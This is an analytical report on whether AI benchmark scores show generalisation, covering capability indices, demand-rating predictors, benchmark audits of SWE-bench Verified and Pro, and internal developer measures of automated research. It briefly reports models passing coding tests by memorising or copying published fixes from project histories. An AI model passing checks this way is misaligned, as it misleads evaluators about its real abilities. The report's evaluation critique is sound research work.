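The correlation could reflect a general ability that helps with every task, or it could come from shared training priorities. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that companies may improve each field separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure that every release is better in many of them. Scores would then rise together without any common cause inside the model.

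Scale alone could have the same effect, because a larger model trained on more text fits more of everything in that text. Ho and colleagues examined three families of Llama models, each with a single training recipe. Within a family, capability rose roughly with the logarithm of training computation. On average, a tenfold increase in computation added about 0.39 units, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Developers therefore don't need new data for particular fields to raise the index, though each family had only four models.

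The wide range of models also makes the correlation look stronger. Models released years apart differ in size, data and methods, so newer ones are better at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, close enough that specialisation can easily decide which of two models does better on a given task. A strong correlation across all models is therefore little help in choosing between the leading ones.

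The explanations make different predictions about tasks that developers have not prepared for. General ability should raise scores on these tasks too, but separate work on each field should not. Scale should raise them to the extent that the training corpus contains relevant material.

Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret, and it considers it unlikely that developers trained them on that game. It also reports that models write large programs nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. These results count against the idea that every gain comes from targeted data. But they don't separate general ability from scale, and rare programming languages share much of their structure with common ones. Epoch AI says it is less clear how far abilities generalise to tasks less similar to the training data.

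### Rating what a task demands

To predict results on an untried task, researchers need a way to judge its difficulty before any model attempts it. A Cambridge-led study in the journal Nature does this by rating the questions themselves. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate every question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above:

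- Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds.
- Five cover knowledge, such as natural science or everyday facts.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is, and how much work it involves.

A nineteenth rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. In one puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

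The levels are meant to have the same meaning on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve a question at level l, so about one in 1,000 can solve a question at level 4. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus ratings of five of the researchers.

The researchers then fitted an ability profile for each of 15 language models, one scale at a time:

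1. Keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being measured.
2. Calculate the share of these questions that the model gets right at each level.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the shares, and take the level at which the model succeeds half the time as its ability.

The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the selected questions right. If a tester added many copies of the level-5 questions to the test, the average would fall below 40%, but the share of correct answers at each level, and so the ability, would stay the same. This is the advantage of a profile over an average score, which depends on how many hard questions the test contains.

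Profiles also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question is rated 2 or lower on those scales, but only 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad problems with ratings of about 4 and 5. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that both sides are partly right, because their tests demand different levels of the same abilities. The ratings do not show whether a model reached its level by reasoning or by practising similar questions.

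The same ratings showed that none of the 20 benchmarks both covered a wide range of the abilities its designers had named and kept other demands low. The questions in one logical reasoning test, taken from civil service exams, varied most in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. A high score on such a test is a poor guide to results on another test with the same label.

### How well the ratings predict

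Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions with random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than with the profiles. They trained a separate forest for each language model to estimate, from a question's 19 ratings, the chance that the model would answer correctly. For comparison, they fine-tuned a small Llama model to make the same estimate from the question's text.

They scored the predictions in two ways. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The second is calibration error, the average gap between the estimated and actual rates of success. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate language models.

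| Questions held back from the predictor | AUROC, ratings | Calibration error, ratings | AUROC, fine-tuned Llama | Calibration error, fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 1 point | 0.84 | 4 points |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 0.79 | 7.5 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | Much lower than for whole tasks | – |

An average score has an AUROC of 0.5 in every row, because it gives the same estimate for every question in a test. This makes it a weak baseline here, since averages aren't meant to distinguish between questions. People use them to choose between models, and Zhou and colleagues accept that they work for this to some extent. The fine-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison. On random questions, the ratings were no better than the Llama at distinguishing successes from failures, but their estimated success rates were closer to the actual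 ones. On new tasks, the ratings did better on both measures.

Predictions worsened most on new benchmarks for reasoning models, the kind most like those now in use. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025 preprint) reports that holding back whole benchmarks lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the 63 tasks covered. They expect wider coverage to make predictions as good on new benchmarks as on familiar ones, but have not shown this. The preprint also reports that six of the ratings predict about as well as all 19, so the evidence for 18 separately useful abilities is weaker than the profiles suggest.

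The held-back benchmarks were "out of distribution" in the sense that they were new to the random forest, but they were not necessarily new to the language models. All of them were public by December 2024, and some of the models may have trained on them. GPT-4o's rating of how unusual a question is is only a guess at whether a model trained on it, because GPT-4o cannot search another model's training data. The study is therefore good evidence that results on some public benchmarks predict results on others, but it doesn't show whether the same predictions would hold on tasks outside a model's training.

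### When the leading model loses its lead

*Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (Iqbal, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that beats another on a basic task still beats it when the task changes. The models had to pick out time expressions, such as "Monday", and words for events, such as "announced", from sentences in news reports. The study combined six models with seven styles of prompt, giving 42 configurations.

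The researchers changed the task by giving the models whole documents instead of sentences, asking for times and events together, and replacing the news with clinical notes. They also swapped some vocabulary and altered the wording. Whenever one configuration clearly beat another on the basic task, they checked whether it stayed ahead.

For time expressions, the lead usually held with longer texts, combined tasks and disturbed wording, but much less often on clinical notes. The pattern was similar for events, though the lead was even less reliable on clinical notes. The ranking of configurations there was negatively correlated with their rankings on the other tests, so configurations that did better elsewhere tended to do worse on clinical notes. The next table gives F1 scores for events when the prompt contained only rules. F1 combines the share of events found with the share of answers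 that were right, and 1 is perfect.

| Model (active parameters) | News sentences | Whole documents | Swapped vocabulary | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (17 billion) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Qwen (22 billion) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Mistral (13 billion) | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Llama scored highest of the three models on news but lowest on clinical notes, so a hospital that chose it for its news score would have picked the worst one. Larger models were not always better either. With the same prompt, going from 3 billion to 123 billion parameters raised a Mistral model's score on news from 0.60 to 0.79 but lowered its score on clinical notes from 0.44 to 0.32.

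Part of the reversal may come from a change in what counts as an event. The most common events in the news data include "said" and "talks", while those in the clinical data include "admission" and "the floor". A model that correctly applied the news definition would miss many of the clinical events. This would be a case of the "new rule" from the first section, in which failure doesn't necessarily mean poor generalisation.

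Iqbal and colleagues recommend putting worked examples from the news in the prompt, because this made the models' rankings on clinical notes more predictable. But their results show that replacing the rules with such examples also lowered the clinical scores for events in five of the six models, with Mistral's falling from 0.45 to 0.26.

The study shows that success under several changes, including greater length, does not always predict success under another. It covers one narrow skill and no leading commercial model, so it cannot establish how often leads disappear in general.

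### Similar tests and arbitrary units

Critics can object that all this evidence comes from tests that resemble one another. Public benchmarks mostly have short questions with easily checked answers, and Zhou and colleagues discarded questions that their automatic graders could not mark consistently. Predictions worsened gradually, though, as the held-back material became less familiar, and an AUROC of 0.75 on whole new benchmarks is still far above chance. But the clinical notes show why we can't assume the same gradual decline in every new field.

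An index also has no natural unit. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is as large as a rise from 2.5 to 3.0 only because the formula assumes a certain curve, and the choice of benchmarks affects every estimate. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that a model is halfway to some goal, depend on the choice of curve and benchmarks much more than a ranking does.

Ho and colleagues reply by converting capability scores into METR's task lengths. In their fit, a gain of about 0.19 units doubles the length of task that a model can complete. This gives the scale a meaning, but only for the kinds of task that METR timed, and Epoch AI notes that METR's measure has since reached its limit. Zhou and colleagues tie their levels to the share of people who could solve a question, which is easier to interpret, but they have not yet tested groups of people to see whether one person in 1,000 can solve a level-4 question.

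Despite both problems, an index can still predict which of two very different models will do better on a familiar kind of test. The problems matter more when a developer cites a rising index as evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks.

### What a convincing test would withhold

A stronger test of the fourth step would hold back all results from the new field, not only a set of questions. The predictor should not see even other models' results, since these would reveal how hard the tasks are. The tasks would have to be written after the language models were finished, so that the models could not have trained on them. The models' developers should not know the format in advance, or they could prepare for it, as they could for ARC-AGI-3's games.

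The researchers would then publish their predictions before running any model. They would need several models with nearly equal index values but different strengths, because almost any method can distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5. They would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a right answer, so that no one mistakes a change of definition for a failure to generalise.

The result would be most useful if the researchers compared how well the ability profiles, the single index and each model's score on the most similar public benchmark predict results on other tasks. If the similar benchmark predicted best, familiarity with that kind of task would be a likely explanation for success. If the index predicted equally well in fields with no similar benchmark, that would be much better evidence of a general ability, though that ability could still come from scale.

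## What a developer's internal benchmarks can and cannot show

An internal benchmark is a test that a developer builds or runs itself and that outsiders cannot fully check. A strong test of whether success carries over to new tasks needs tasks that were not in any model's training data, and a developer is in the best position to run such a test on its own system. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of the training data, but it also prevents people who might find faults in the tasks from seeing them.

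### What a developer can do that outsiders can't

A developer testing its own model doesn't have to send its questions to anyone, whereas Scale AI had to send its GSM1k questions to the companies whose models it tested. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI has experts in each field write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says this takes a lot of resources.

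A developer can also measure its models' success on real work. OpenAI's researchers give jobs to coding agents, which are models that write and run programs with some independence, and the company can check how those jobs turned out. Real jobs often come with vague instructions and half-finished code, which benchmark designers tend to remove.

A developer's main advantage in the second step of the inference, showing that the test lies outside the training, is access to the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K and the AIME. The researchers looked for shared passages, near-copies and similar meanings, which might catch the reworded questions that standard filters miss. The comparison covers only one set of training tasks, but a developer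 that controls every stage of training could extend it to the data from every stage. It could also leave a whole kind of problem out of the data and then test the model on it.

### Training with the test in mind

Developers also know what their tests look like when they choose training data. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that this probably influences reinforcement learning. Pre-training involves little choice of data, because developers use nearly all the text they can get. For reinforcement learning, they have to decide which environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring attempts) to build. Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams producing new ones. Those teams want good scores on release day, so they ask what training would help with the evaluations, perhaps without noticing that they are training for the test.

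Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who does very well after 100 hours. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are more like the first. He offered this as a possible explanation for why models do so well on evaluations but make basic mistakes in use. He also suggested that reinforcement learning may contribute by making models too narrowly focused.

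An earlier experiment on models that are now old measured how large the effect of such training can be. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, took 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers had begun to report adding question-and-answer data to pre-training, or choosing their data by its effect on benchmarks. The researchers fitted the formula

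score = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

C is the amount of training computation, c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and there was no longer a statistically significant difference between the two groups. To check whether practice explained the original gap, the researchers fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice material and compared them with the unmodified originals. This produced a similar gap, which disappeared when both groups were then fine-tuned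 on the practice material.

This doesn't prove that practice caused the original gap. Newer models might have learned more mathematics from better general text, and 600,000 practice problems could have erased that lead too. A comparison of question formats is more convincing. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

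| Questions | Format | Advantage of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | About 7 points |
| MMLU | Cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag | Cloze | Small, not significant |
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag | Multiple choice | Roughly as large as on MMLU |
| ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, after equal practice | Multiple choice | Small, not significant |

If newer models had known more, or had memorised the answers, they should have been ahead in both formats. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were mostly better at multiple-choice questions. A developer could therefore raise a model's MMLU score without contamination and without teaching the model more about the subjects MMLU covers.

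Giving every model the same practice also moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and by as many as 21. It also affected the dispute over emergent abilities, because after 64,000 practice examples, scores on MMLU began to rise at about a seventeenth of the computation previously needed. The scoring method could not explain the original jump on MMLU, which remained under a measure that gives partial credit.

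Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this kind of training as cheating, and they doubt that anyone can detect or forbid it. They propose giving every model the same practice before the test. This makes comparisons fairer, but suitable practice material may be expensive or unavailable. The results also can't show what a model does without practice, which is what matters for generalisation.

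A developer could still apply the method to an internal benchmark. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by 20 points. The developer could train the older model on the new environments that most resemble the benchmark and test it again. If the gap disappears, most of the gain probably came from those environments. Outsiders can't do this without the environments and the older model.

### Amodei's case that broad training generalises

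Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a more favourable view of reinforcement learning in Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview. He compares it with early pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, and improvement on that text did not carry over well to other tasks. Amodei says generalisation appeared only with GPT-2, which learned from a broad collection of web pages. For example, he recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

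Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks. On this view, developers don't build environments to cover every skill, just as they don't collect text to cover every sentence. He also says that training on tasks with checkable answers already brings substantial gains on tasks without them. He is slightly less sure that the gains will extend to all such tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

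Patel asked why companies spend so much teaching models to use particular office programs if the models can learn such things as they go. Amodei replied that he could speak only for his own company. A developer may want both a general ability and reliable use of common software, so the spending doesn't refute Amodei.

The materials experiments exposed a weakness in the comparison with GPT-2. A broader training set teaches more general methods, but it also makes many formerly unfamiliar tests familiar. A model trained on a thousand environments will probably do better on the next benchmark whether Sutskever's account or Amodei's is correct. Amodei also says that scores on mathematics contests and many other kinds of task rise steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning. If the model practises those kinds of task, the trend, like a scaling law, shows improvement on familiar problems.

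The reinforcement learning studies described earlier support part of each view. Training produced abilities that carried over to other tasks, but mainly to those whose component skills the model already had. A developer could test the disagreement at full scale by leaving out all environments of one kind, such as those involving spreadsheets, and measuring how much the rest of the training improves spreadsheet work. The developer would then have to report the result even if it was unflattering.

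### Faults in the tests themselves

A test can also grade answers incorrectly. The clearest evidence comes from two public programming benchmarks audited in detail by OpenAI, a developer with an interest in the scores.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and has to fix the bug. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, a year later. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes these tasks as using code that models have not yet seen.

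OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of SWE-bench Pro, which followed the one of SWE-bench Verified.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts | 286 that an automatic filter had flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per task | Five engineers per task, and separately AI agents supervised by a researcher |
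| Tasks judged faulty | At least 59.4% of the 138 | 249 by the engineers, 200 by the agents and researcher |
| Share of the whole test | At least 16% | 34% or 27% |

The most common flaw in SWE-bench Verified was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description, so many correct fixes failed. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

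Such checks make models look worse than they are, but memorisation can make them look better. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one task, the hidden checks required an option that was introduced in a later version of the software, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that option. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of the published fixes, and it stopped reporting scores on the test.

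OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At the higher rate, the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were faulty, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 faulty ones. Some of these probably had weak checks that accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers counted as the main problem in about 69 tasks. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

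The exact share of faulty tasks is uncertain. The engineers and the agents gave different totals. A separate one-person audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

A developer gains if people discount its failures. The Verified audit examined only tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed, so it could find overly strict checks much more easily than overly weak ones. But its findings about memory also cast doubt on OpenAI's own scores, which makes the audit more credible. The Pro audit looked for weak checks as well.

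Both tests had careful designers and many users, but SWE-bench Verified was in use for about 18 months before this audit. Since the tasks were public, outsiders could check them and disagree about the number of faults. An internal benchmark could have as many faults, and outsiders could not find them. A developer could reduce this risk by having engineers who did not write the tasks review a random sample, including tasks that the model passed.

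### Measures that outsiders cannot check

Some recent internal measures have no fixed set of questions. In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records and rated the work on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and no measured area reached AL5.

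Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. A model could rate work as successful because the report on it sounds confident, and a change of rating model between February and August could by itself raise the figure.

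Even if every rating were accurate, the share of tasks Claude leads could rise without any improvement in its ability. Suppose Claude leads 10 of 100 tasks. Agents then make small experiments so easy to run that staff request 22 more, and Claude leads them all. The share is now 32 of 122, or 26%, although Claude still leads only 10 of the original 100. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for a change in the mix of tasks to explain fully, but an outsider can't tell how much it contributed without knowing how the mix changed.

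OpenAI made a related claim the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The evidence includes success rates on real staff requests, as judged by an AI classifier. These rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths.

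The published rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If, of 100 requests, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the published rate would be 67%, but the true rate could be between 40% and 80%. Staff also choose what to hand over, and may avoid jobs they expect an agent to get wrong. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction. But the third step of the inference excludes outside help, so a success after a correction is weaker evidence about the model.

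OpenAI also reports that its research staff use 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, planning remained a very small part of it.

One strength of these measures is that research on unreleased models is often new, so nobody can look up the answer. But a system could be trained on records of earlier work, which would make the next month's requests close to in-distribution. A new experiment can also be an ordinary variation on the last one. Neither percentage separates routine programming from research that needs an unfamiliar method, so neither is direct evidence of generalisation. A better test of generalisation would apply First Proof's approach to AI research,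 with the scientists who supplied the questions judging the system's work.

Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. For *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, METR's reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Developers still choose whether to give such access. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated R&D as almost entirely dependent on patchy releases by companies.

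### From passing checks to useful work

An accurate benchmark score can still be a poor guide to useful work. A software project's maintainers decide whether to accept a change, and they care whether the code is complete, readable and consistent with the rest of the program. Automatic checks cover only part of this. Because SWE-bench Pro has weak checks, code can pass even when the repair is incomplete, and a maintainer would have good reason to reject that code.

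Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its own programs in May 2026. This measure is closer to practice than a benchmark, because the company accepted the code for use. But it doesn't show how hard the code was to write or how much people corrected it.

Amodei himself calls the share of lines of code written by AI "a very weak criterion". In his interview with Patel, he distinguishes between writing 90% of the code and doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, which include setting up equipment, testing features and writing memos. Patel's impression, which he did not support with measurements, was that people start many projects with AI but that there has not been a large increase in new software.

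A simple calculation shows how a large gain on one task can become a small gain overall. If programming takes a share f of the working time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by the factor

1 / (1 − f + f / s)

If programming takes up 40% of the job (f = 0.4) and becomes five times as fast (s = 5), the whole job becomes only 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47, times as fast, even if the model never makes a mistake. The tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck, and OpenAI makes a similar point about its own figures.

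A capable model may also produce few results at first because companies are slow to adopt it. Amodei says large companies need time for legal review, security permissions and changes to old software. He still considers adoption fast, and cites Anthropic's revenue, which grew roughly tenfold a year to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Patel replies that a model should be easier to bring in than a new employee, since it can read a company's documents in minutes and the company can copy one it already trusts.

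Revenue is good evidence that customers find a system useful, but they may use it mostly for familiar work. A small economic effect doesn't show that the system generalises poorly either, because bottlenecks or slow adoption could explain it. Sutskever's example of a model that fixes one bug, introduces another and then brings back the first is more informative about ability, because adoption can't explain it. It is one anecdote, but a developer could turn it into evidence by counting how often such loops occur in real use and checking whether they are more common in unfamiliar programs.

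### What an outsider would need to see

An outsider would need to know how the test overlaps with the training before crediting a claim of generalisation. A count of copied questions isn't enough, since multiple-choice practice raised scores even when no test questions were copied. The developer should also describe any training environments and purchased data that resemble the test, say when it added them, and report separate scores for tasks that resemble the training and tasks that don't.

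Developers also need to be open about how they choose tasks. If a developer tries ten internal tests and publishes only the three best results, the selection can mislead even if each figure is accurate. The developer could prevent this by fixing the list of tasks before training ends and giving a dated copy to an outside body, which would not reveal the tasks to competitors. It would then have to explain any task it later dropped.

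Developers should report every attempt, including failures, uncertain outcomes, abandoned runs and the scores of earlier versions of the model, along with the number of tries allowed on each task. Otherwise, an outsider can't distinguish a system that usually succeeds from one that succeeded once in 64 attempts.

A developer's report should also describe the harness, including its tools, memory, limits on time and computation, and any human corrections. Results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much memory features alone can change a score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, is a useful example because it documents the software and hardware used and reproduces the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4.

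Repeating a test can confirm a score without showing that the test is sound. Scores had been reproduced on a benchmark that OpenAI later judged to be about 30% broken. Outside evaluators would also have to inspect the tasks and write new ones, which they wouldn't need to publish. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees.

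Those evaluators could check a figure such as the 26% by rating a random sample of 200 tasks by hand. The standard error would be √(0.26 × 0.74 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 26% from 15%. To learn about generalisation, they would then have to identify which of the 200 tasks differed from anything in Claude's training and compare Claude's success on those tasks with its success on the rest.
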